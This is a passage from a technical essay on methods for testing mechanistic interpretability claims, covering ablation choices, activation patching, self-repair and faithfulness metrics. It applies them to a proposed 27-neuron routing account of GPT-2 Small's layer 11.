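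Causal abstraction is a related idea with a more developed theory. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's low-level workings. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and setting a variable to a new value gives the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network.

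Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone believes it first computes the sum of the first two and stores it in a certain group of neurons. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network should output 6. We then replace that group's activations with those from the input (4, 5, 6), where the stored sum would be 9. If the belief is correct, the output changes to 9 + 3 = 12. If the output is still 6, the network doesn't use the group in this way. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas this test also checks whether the output changes as predicted.

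Researchers must first guess which neurons correspond to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that if they test the wrong correspondence, they may miss a real structure.

If Balogh's pseudocode for layer 11 were an algorithm in this sense, setting N2123 to zero should send every token down the ordinary path. But this barely changes the model's perplexity, so the pseudocode's "if" condition fails as a step in an algorithm. Balogh accepts this and calls the program diagnostic. It therefore has to be judged as a description of states that occur together, and is not yet a mechanism by this standard.

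### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to guarantee its performance without trying every input. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. At the other extreme, an empty proof takes no work but guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero. An explanation is valuable to the extent that it allows a shorter proof whose guaranteed accuracy is still close to the model's true accuracy.

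In these models, the single attention head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and it copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. The table gives averages for three of them. The last column gives the estimated number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold.

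| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Separate the model's pathways, then check each | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention produces a weighted average, so correct answers on these sequences guarantee correct answers on the more varied ones. The third proof needs 16 times less computation than the second, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower because it relies on a description of the model that is only approximately true.

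A proof is also a stricter test than ordinary ablation. Gross and colleagues compare it to an ablation that sets everything outside the account to the worst possible value instead of an average. This prevents researchers from overlooking a component that matters only occasionally, but it also makes the standard very hard to meet, since many small errors that cancel in practice might add up in the worst case. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the provable error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the account is wrong, or only that nobody knows how to prove that the errors cancel.

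### Networks in which every neuron has a role

The models in that study had no MLP layers. Neuron-level accounts come closest to the standard of a proof in small networks that do arithmetic. The best example is addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 after 58 (so 50 + 20 gives 11). Earlier studies had described the inputs and outputs of the MLP in such networks as combinations of sines and cosines, but had not explained how the MLP turns one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step in a one-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons.

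They found that the neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. Neuron i also has a phase φ_i, which shifts its wave to one side. Leaving aside a factor that is the same for the whole group, the neuron's activation on the inputs a and b is ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ_i)], and it changes the logit of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ_i). The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons of a group therefore approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

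∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, a + b modulo 59. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve.

In this account, no neuron is more important than the rest of its group. A frequency, a phase and a width are enough to describe what each of the 512 neurons does. Over all inputs, the sum of rectangles differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Without trying every input, Yip and colleagues can prove only a looser error bound of 48 to 70 per cent, but any bound below 100 per cent means that the account carries some information. In 100 of the 151 such networks they trained, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies.

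Even this account was incomplete at first. The factor set aside above, |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, so the network should have trouble telling the answers apart for those pairs. But a formula without the factor explained 98 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with 86 per cent for the formula that includes it. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a much weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the main wave fails. A model can therefore rely on a component for certain inputs even if that component contributes little to a neuron's overall activity.

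Proofs can also settle disagreements between plausible accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. Two earlier teams had explained such networks by different algorithms, but Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation. They then found further structure in the weights and used it to construct an idealised version of each network. If the idealised version gives the right answer by a wide margin, and the real logits provably differ from the ideal ones by less than that margin, the real network must be right too. This nearly meets the standard of a human-written replacement, and it adds a proof of accuracy. The method guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks and ran three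 times as fast as checking every input.

The arithmetic tasks have exactly defined correct answers and so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. Ordinary text has neither property, so nobody can expect this kind of proof for a layer of GPT-2 Small. The arithmetic networks still provide an example of an account that covers a whole MLP, with a short rule that applies to every neuron and errors that can be measured.

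### Why an exact sum explains nothing

Balogh's account of layer 11 has a form of exactness too, since the tiers and the rest of the layer add up to the original output:

MLP(x) = Core(x) + Differentiators(x) + Specialists(x) + Remainder(x)

The sum has no separate term for the seven consensus neurons, so their output must be in the remainder, along with the unnamed neurons' output. Balogh reports a cosine similarity of 0.99999994 between this sum and the original output, and the abstract describes a decomposition of all 3,072 neurons "to numerical precision". Because the sum includes the remainder, this close match does not measure how well the routing program accounts for the layer, though a reader could easily think it does.

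It measures nothing of the kind. Take any set S of neurons and add up the contributions of the members and the non-members separately:

MLP(x) = [sum of h_n · w_n for n in S] + [sum of h_n · w_n for n not in S] + b_proj

This is true because the order of addition doesn't matter. It holds for every input, for trained and random weights, and for every choice of S. There are about 10^66 ways to choose 27 neurons out of 3,072, and all of them give the original output, apart from tiny rounding errors.

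An observation supports a hypothesis only when it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. If the 27 neurons had nothing to do with routing and Balogh had picked them at random, the sum would match just as well. The match therefore gives us no reason to think the 27 neurons form a program rather than an arbitrary selection.

The point doesn't depend on neurons. One of the researchers discussing causal scrubbing below Redwood Research's post notes that one may always write

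MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

for any function f. Let f(x) be the number of letters in the current token multiplied by some fixed vector. The equation is still exact, and nobody would conclude that the layer counts letters. The same commenter adds that the hypothesis proper is the claim that the second term is unimportant. That claim can be false, and an experiment can test it, for instance by swapping the second term for its value on another input.

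Exact summation is still useful because it ensures that later experiments on the tiers are experiments on GPT-2 Small itself. Sparse autoencoders lack this advantage because they only approximate a model's activations. But the approximation also makes their reconstruction error informative, since a bad dictionary would have a larger error. Once researchers add the error back as an extra component, as Arora and colleagues allow in their comparison, the autoencoder's sum also becomes exact, and its exactness is as uninformative as that of the tiers.

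An account of layer 11 would be better supported if it included a testable claim about the remainder. The claim might be that the layer works almost as well with the remainder fixed at its average, that the remainder can be swapped between tokens for which the 27 neurons are in the same state, or that it follows a rule that a person can write down. The code currently computes the remainder with the model's own weights, so the sum is correct whether or not anyone understands what the neurons in the remainder do.

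### Complete with respect to which question?

A list of all of GPT-2 Small's weights is enough to reproduce every output, but it is not an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) assesses explanations of neural networks by several virtues, including accuracy, precision and simplicity. The table of proofs above shows how these can conflict. An account that a person can follow has to leave things out, and whether an omission matters depends on what the account is meant to explain.

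The score for the 26-head circuit, for example, compares "Mary" with "John", so the circuit concerns why the model ranks one name above the other. The sentences used for ablation differ from the originals only in their names. Ablation therefore preserves whatever makes GPT-2 Small predict a name after "gave a drink to", and the circuit doesn't explain that prediction. The researchers also left every MLP intact when scoring the circuit, but when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit may be a nearly complete account of which attention heads carry the information about the names, but it is far from a complete account of how the model produces "Mary".

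We can ask which of a few typical states layer 11 is in when it processes this token, what vector it adds to the residual stream, and why the model continues with "moon". Knowing the on-off states of 27 neurons might completely answer the first question but help little with the other two. Balogh claims legibility only for the routing. Limiting the claim this way is legitimate, just as it is legitimate for the 26-head circuit to leave arithmetic unexplained.

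Routing has to be defined independently of the neurons proposed to explain it. If "routing" means only what the 27 neurons record, the account is complete by definition and no experiment could count against it. *Interpretability in the Wild* avoids this by choosing a task and a score that anyone can compute without knowing the circuit. For routing in layer 11, the equivalent would be a measurable effect on the model's predictions, along with a prediction of how much of that effect should remain when the other neurons are ablated and how much should disappear when the named neurons are ablated.

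## What can ablation and patching show about a set of neurons?

To test a prediction about named neurons, a researcher runs the model with those neurons altered and compares its output with the intact model's. An altered neuron still needs a value, because the model multiplies that value by the neuron's output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. No value simply removes the neuron, so the researcher has to choose one, and the measured effect can depend heavily on the choice.

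### What to put in the neuron's place

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on 90 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 2.7. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 on every token, and mean ablation sets it to 2.7. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation from a run on another text drawn at random, which is 3 nine times out of ten whatever the current token is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add a method that sets the activation to the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on average, to the intact model's. No formula gives this constant, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

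All four methods delete the same information, because the new value never depends on the current text, but they insert different values. Li and Janson distinguish the harm caused by deletion from what they call spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the rest of the model. If we set the example neuron to 0 on an ordinary token, later layers receive a value that normally accompanies rare tokens, and they may process the token as if it were rare. The other neurons keep their ordinary values, so later layers may also receive a combination that never occurred in training and that the model had no reason to learn to handle.

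Zeroing all seven consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small on an ordinary token usually creates a combination of activations that the model rarely produces naturally, because N2123 is usually silent on such tokens too. By Balogh's figures, all eight neurons are silent together on only about 0.12 per cent of tokens. Zeroing N2123 disturbs the model much less often, since its activation is already close to zero on most tokens. These neurons are in layer 11, the last layer, so the unusual state doesn't pass through later layers as it would from a middle layer.

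Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss of any method whose replacement value is independent of the text. Let g(a) be the average loss when the neuron has the constant value a. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the mean, and resampling gives an average of g over many values. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of g, so none of these can be lower. Like the other replacement values, the best constant carries no information about the text, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss under the other methods entirely to spoofing.

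They measured the differences for attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They also included counterfactual ablation, which copies the activation from a matching sentence with different names. The last column below gives, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each method.

| Method | Value inserted | Question a researcher can answer | Optimal loss as share of this loss |
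|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What changes if the component adds nothing to the stream? | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over a dataset | What changes if the component stops varying within that dataset? | 33.0% |
| Resample | Value from a random text | What changes if the component varies as usual, but without regard to the text? | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched text | What depends on the difference between the two texts? | 88.9% |
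| Optimal | Best constant | How well can the rest of the model do without the component's information? | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, so most of the damage it measures comes from the inserted zero. Zero ablation also changes which components look important. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These figures do not cover single neurons, where the gaps may be larger or smaller. Counterfactual ablation also has drawbacks. The replacement still depends on the text and can carry useful information, and ordinary prose, unlike template sentences, rarely has an obvious matching text.

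The best ablation method also varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the coordinates inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B. The intact model's top prediction was right on 60.1 per cent of tokens. Replacing the coordinates with zeros lowered this to 48.0 per cent, with their means to 49.7, and with their most common values to 51.3. Resampled values lowered it to between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent, but these were unusually misleading because they came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. When 90 per cent of RoBERTa's coordinates were ablated, zeros did better than the most common values.

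These coordinates aren't neurons in the sense used here, because no activation function acts on them. Most of them vary around zero, which is why Pochinkov and colleagues think setting them to zero works fairly well. The same reasoning counts against zeroing an MLP neuron that is active on 88 per cent of tokens. Zero ablation is still common, though. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines ablation for locating components as setting them to zero, and treats the resulting drop in performance as a measure of necessity, although some of that drop may be spoofing.

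### Breaking a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Patching between two prompts allows a more specific question, and the direction of the patch determines whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". To test necessity, a researcher inserts the neurons' activations from the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. To test sufficiency, the researcher inserts the Colosseum activations into a run on the Louvre prompt and checks whether this restores "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these procedures noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric.

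Patching can detect only neurons that respond to the difference between the prompts. A neuron that responds to the need for a place name next will have much the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes little, however important it is. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find the parts that track the language of the text. Testing a claim that certain neurons route tokens therefore requires pairs of prompts that differ in the supposed route and in as little else as possible.

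A neuron that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron alone is sufficient, because its clean activation reflects the head's output. The later a neuron is in the model, the more its clean activation reflects the output of other components. If restoring the 27 neurons of layer 11 recovered a prediction, part of the recovery would be due to the 11 layers before it and the attention heads of layer 11.

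Restoring a few components in a corrupted run also lets the clean signal pass through later components outside the set. In the faithfulness test, a researcher prevents this by running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the set.

### Redundant neurons and jointly required neurons

Suppose neurons A and B are both active on a clean prompt and both silent on a corrupted one. In one model they are redundant, so the behaviour occurs if at least one is active. In another they are jointly required, so it occurs only if both are active.

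| Run | Active neurons | Behaviour if redundant (OR) | Behaviour if jointly required (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unchanged | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| Clean, A removed | B | Yes | No |
| Clean, B removed | A | Yes | No |
| Clean, both removed | None | No | No |
| Corrupted, unchanged | None | No | No |
| Corrupted, A restored | A | Yes | No |
| Corrupted, B restored | B | Yes | No |
| Corrupted, both restored | A, B | Yes | Yes |

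A researcher who only removed neurons one at a time would conclude that neither redundant neuron matters, and one who only restored them one at a time would miss both jointly required neurons. In the AND column, restoring A alone changes nothing, although the model cannot produce the behaviour without A. This contradicts *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts and states that an unchanged output after a restoration means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

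Joint removal distinguishes the cases. Let L(A) be the loss from removing A, and compute

interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

If the behaviour counts as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the redundant pair and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the jointly required pair. It is 0 if the neurons make separate, additive contributions.

The effects of last-layer neurons on the logits are nearly additive, because only the final normalisation makes them interact. The neurons can still look redundant or jointly necessary if the researcher measures only whether the model's top choice is correct. Suppose neurons A and B each add 2 to the correct token's logit lead over its nearest rival. If the lead is −1 without them, it rises to 1 with one neuron and 3 with both, so either neuron is enough. If the lead is −3 without them, one neuron raises it only to −1, and the model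 needs both to reach 1. Measuring the lead itself would show that each neuron contributes 2 in both cases.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 Small. They studied connections between components, not neurons, and called the additive case an ADDER gate. They prove that noising can fully recover AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while denoising can fully recover OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits automatically rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant connections. For example, a search that tests connections one by one discards the first of two redundant connections because removing it changes nothing. The second then becomes indispensable, so the search keeps it, and the order of the search determines which of the two ends up in the circuit.

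Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising searches. They classified a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as ADDER if both did. To check the classification, they removed one or two connections into the same component, repeating this 30 times for each component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is nearly guaranteed because OR connections are defined as ones that noising didn't find. The comparisons between removing one and two connections are better evidence.

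The combined search also gave more stable circuits. With one popular method and circuits of 1,000 connections for the Mary and John task, two circuits from noising alone differed, on average, by about 90 more connections than two circuits from the combined search. The combined circuits were no more faithful than the ordinary ones, so faithfulness alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer them. AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while OR gates nearly always joined components with the same function. The classification depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

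### When the rest of the model compensates

In the OR example, B was active all along, but a model can also respond to an ablation by changing what later components do, which is known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's favoured token. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation may also damage later layers.

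In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the favoured token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might make it robust to losing them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

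*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of facts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. A model could compensate fully for the loss of a head on one token and barely at all for the loss of the same head on another, and sometimes removing the head raised the logit.

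Some of this compensation does not involve any backup mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small groups of neurons often do much of the compensating, but that the groups change with the text. On the tokens where Pythia-160M, a small open model, compensated most for the loss of one head, no neuron in the last MLP layer was among the ten strongest contributors more than 16 per cent of the time.

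The final normalisation compensates as well, and this matters most for layer 11. Normalisation divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the length of the stream. If an ablation changes this factor to S′ and no other component reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributed 0.5 and the ablation reduces S by 2 per cent. Then S/S′ is about 1.02, and the change is 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20. More than half of the loss has disappeared because the model divides everything else by a smaller number. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most when Rushing and Nanda used resampling, and on all of them when they used zeros. Across many layers, they estimate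 that normalisation makes up for very roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for attention heads, but the formula applies to anything that writes to the residual stream, including neurons in the last layer. Normalisation can therefore offset the removal of N2123 even though no attention head or MLP comes after it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation. But N2123 and the other three entropy neurons among the 27 act through that factor, so fixing it could hide their main effect. Running the ablation once with the factor fixed and once with it free to change would show how much of the effect passes through normalisation.

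A null result from one neuron is ambiguous for other reasons too. Another neuron in the same layer may already supply enough of the same output. Perplexity may also be too broad a measure, since an average can hide a large effect on a few tokens, and effects that improve predictions on some tokens and worsen them on others can cancel out. Balogh's finding that zeroing N2123 barely changes perplexity needs checking against each of these possibilities.

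### Patching a direction instead of whole neurons

Positive results can also mislead, particularly when researchers patch a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda describes "an interpretability illusion for subspace activation patching", and simple arithmetic shows how such an illusion is possible.

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 0 on prompt P and 2 on prompt Q, but nothing later in the model uses its output. Neuron B has an activation of 0 on both prompts, but each unit of its activation would add 3 to some logit. Patching the diagonal direction, in which A and B have equal weight, moves the activations on P from (0, 0) along the diagonal until their position on it matches that of the activations on Q, (2, 0). They end up at (1, 1), and the logit rises by 3. Patching A alone, B alone or both neurons in full doesn't change the logit.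 The direction seemed informative because A differs between the prompts, but patching it had an effect because it activated B, a dormant pathway that the model uses on neither prompt.

Most directions combine something that later weights use with something they ignore, and patching along such a direction can still give a genuine result. If B had also risen from 0 to 2, the same patch would have moved the activations to (2, 2), where they are on Q, and produced a rise of 6 that occurs in the model. Comparing the patch along the direction with a patch of all the neurons involved distinguishes genuine results from spurious ones. Claims about named neurons are safer in this respect, because patching a whole neuron gives it a value that it has on the other prompt, so the patch cannot activate a neuron that is inactive on both.

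### Faithfulness scores that change with the method

The same set of components can receive widely different scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task, which had originally scored 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Their scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent, depending on the method.

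They varied whether to ablate whole components or only particular connections, whether to replace activations with means or resampled values, and whether to ablate at every token position or spare the positions named in the circuit. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating components. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than sparing the named ones. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specified connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

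The score also depends on when the averaging is done. The original researchers averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated a percentage, but one could also calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating percentages first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. In the real data, some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The average may therefore be good even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences.

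Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the signal that a name should come next, whereas replacing them with zeros destroys it. They also illustrate the point with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so its true algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so the connection is irrelevant under resampling even though it is essential under zero ablation. Three automatic methods had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuits in this model and a similar one. They succeeded perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

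Later work has dealt with parts of the problem. The combined search of Chen and colleagues reduces the differences between circuits found in repeated runs. Arora and colleagues report results for both mean and zero ablation, and warn that zero ablation may produce activations outside the model's normal range. They also repeated their neuron search without matched sentence pairs. In both approaches the score still depends on the method, and Miller and colleagues doubt that a single correct method exists. A percentage for a set of neurons is therefore meaningful only with a full description of the ablation, the text and the calculation.

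### Controls for a claim about a set of neurons

Removing almost any set of active neurons will do some damage, so a claim about 27 of them needs a comparison. The most direct comparison is with random sets from the same layer. Balogh's March preprint used 1,000 random groups, but only to compare patterns of activity. To support a causal claim, a researcher would have to ablate the random sets too, using the same method and text. If 12 of 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage as the named set, the named set would be unusual, but less so than its labels might suggest.

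The random sets should match the named one in how often their neurons are active and in how much they write to the stream. Otherwise the comparison may show only that large outputs matter more than small ones. The norm of the combined output needs to match as well as the neurons' individual norms, because five vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 5 if they point the same way, but only 2.2 if they are at right angles to each other. This could be difficult for the five Core neurons, which produce so much of the layer's output that five others like them are unlikely to exist. A researcher could instead use larger sets with the same combined norm, or add random vectors of the right length to the stream.

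Held-out data also guards against the error introduced by picking the neurons with the largest measured effects. If none of the 3,072 neurons had any effect and the measurements were only random noise, the top 27 would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. On new text, their average would fall to around zero. Arora and colleagues controlled for this by choosing neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and testing them on 40 others. Their test sentences came from the same templates, though, so success on them is weak evidence about other kinds of text. For neurons chosen on Wikipedia, a fair test would include fiction or code. If the researcher uses optimal ablation, the constants also need testing on text not used to fit them.

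A dose-response test multiplies the activations of the named neurons by, for example, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 to see whether the effect changes steadily. This is less informative in the last layer than elsewhere, because the change in the residual stream there is proportional to the dose for any set of neurons. Removing increasing numbers of neurons is more revealing. If the damage grows steadily, their contributions probably add up. If nothing happens until most of them are gone, they are redundant. If the first removal does nearly all the damage, they depend on each other.

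Joint removal is essential, but 27 neurons have too many subsets to test them all. A practical approach is to remove each neuron alone, then each proposed group, then the whole set, and finally to restore one neuron at a time while the other 26 remain ablated. A neuron that has no effect when removed alone but recovers much of the behaviour when restored alone has a redundant partner among the other 26. If a neuron has no effect in either test, the researcher should also remove and restore it together with others before dropping it from the account.

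## Do the 27 neurons account for the layer's routing?

In separate experiments on layer 11, Balogh removed N2123 alone, the tiers of exception neurons, and the whole MLP. A rough estimate from the results is that the 20 exception neurons account for about 13 per cent of the layer's effect on prediction. We can't make the same estimate for all 27 neurons, because Balogh reports removing the seven consensus neurons only as part of the whole MLP.

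### The exception neurons' share of the effect

In the April preprint, Balogh set the activations in each tier to zero and measured perplexity on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The intervals come from resampling whole passages, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Perplexity | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.79 | – | – |
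| Core | 5 | 31.86 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 32.20 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| Specialists | 5 | 31.69 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All three tiers | 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

In the March preprint, Balogh had removed the whole MLP on 499,224 tokens from the same corpus. Perplexity rose from 32.3 to 37.7, or by 16.9 per cent. Perplexity is an exponential, so it is better to compare logarithms, which give the change in average loss per token:

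20 exception neurons: ln(32.44 / 31.79) ≈ 0.020

whole MLP: ln(37.7 / 32.3) ≈ 0.155

share: 0.020 / 0.155 ≈ 0.13

Based on the interval for the 20 neurons alone, the share could be anywhere from 10 to 16 per cent. The two experiments also used different text samples, and the intact model's perplexity differs between the samples by almost as much as it changes when the 20 neurons are removed. Each experiment compares the damaged model with the intact one on the same text, which reduces this problem, but a proper calculation would use the same sample for both experiments.

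Twenty neurons are 0.65 per cent of the layer's neurons, so their effect is about 20 times their share. This is good evidence that the search found neurons that matter more than most. But 87 per cent of the layer's benefit survives without them, which gives the set a completeness score of about 0.87, where a perfect circuit would score 0.

Removing the tiers together raises the loss by 0.020, while the increases from removing them separately add up to only about 0.012. Later attention heads or MLPs can't be compensating for the small removals and failing to compensate for the large one, because none follow this layer. Some of the excess may arise because the loss rises faster than linearly as the correct token's logit falls. For example, if the correct token has a single rival with the same logit, lowering the correct token's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.62, and lowering it by 2 raises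 the loss by 1.43. The tiers may also be redundant with each other, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

The whole-layer figure is also a debatable baseline. Removing the MLP removes all of its computation, including the part a linear map could do, whereas the routing claim is mainly about the part a linear map couldn't do. A closer comparison would measure the effect of replacing the MLP with the best linear map. Earlier work by Balogh found that the first and last layers use most of a model's nonlinearity, while replacing any one of GPT-2 Medium's layers 4 to 18 with a linear substitute raises perplexity by less than 3 per cent. Neither of the later preprints gives the corresponding increase for layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, so the share could be higher or lower than 13 per cent on this measure.

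### Does N2123 do anything?

Balogh reports that setting N2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent at every consensus level. The effect is therefore small even on the few tokens where all seven consensus neurons are inactive, which have little weight in the overall average.

Removing all five Core neurons raises perplexity by only 0.2 per cent, which is evidence against a second possibility, that the other four make N2123 redundant by supplying the same output. Perplexity rises by 2.4 per cent when few consensus neurons are active and falls by 0.4 per cent when many are. Balogh calls this a Simpson's paradox, but it is only an average of two opposite effects. The Core does matter more when few consensus neurons are active, as the program would lead one to expect. Even then, 2.4 per cent is small compared with the increase of 19 to 43 per cent from removing the whole MLP for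 tokens with four or fewer active consensus neurons.

Effects of opposite sign could also cancel within a consensus level. Stolfo and colleagues prevented this by averaging the absolute change in the loss on each token. They fixed one neuron at a time at its mean on 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six entropy neurons, including N2123, with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Holding the final normalisation constant removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it, but did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons.

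The researchers also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model is usually confident in the second half because it can copy from the first. When they capped N2378, one of the Differentiators, at its average activation in the first half, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70 per cent. Capping N2123 in the same way raised entropy slightly, so N2123 has some influence, but there is no sign that it switches the layer between two kinds of processing. The result for N2378 also shows that a change of 1.3 per cent in average perplexity can hide a large effect on particular kinds of text.

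The April preprint includes another removal with a large effect. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used integrated gradients to find the 20 neurons in layer 11 with the most influence on the answer. This method scores a neuron by how the output responds as the neuron's activation increases from a baseline to its actual value. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among the named 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Setting all 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer in 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average across all 20 prompts. The named neurons evidently influence the answers to such prompts. But the removed set varies from prompt to prompt and is nearly two-thirds unnamed, so the experiment doesn't show that the 27 caused the effect.

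### Does the layer do harm when all seven agree?

According to a comment in the routing program, the MLP is counterproductive when at least five consensus neurons are active. The two preprints appear to conflict on this point. The second column below gives the rise in perplexity when Balogh removed the MLP on tokens at each consensus level. The third is calculated from those figures and the number of tokens at each level. The last gives the April measurements of the MLP's effect on the average probability of the correct token.

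| Consensus neurons active | Perplexity without the MLP (March) | Share of the MLP's total benefit | Change in mean probability due to the MLP (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +43.3% | 5% | +0.187 |
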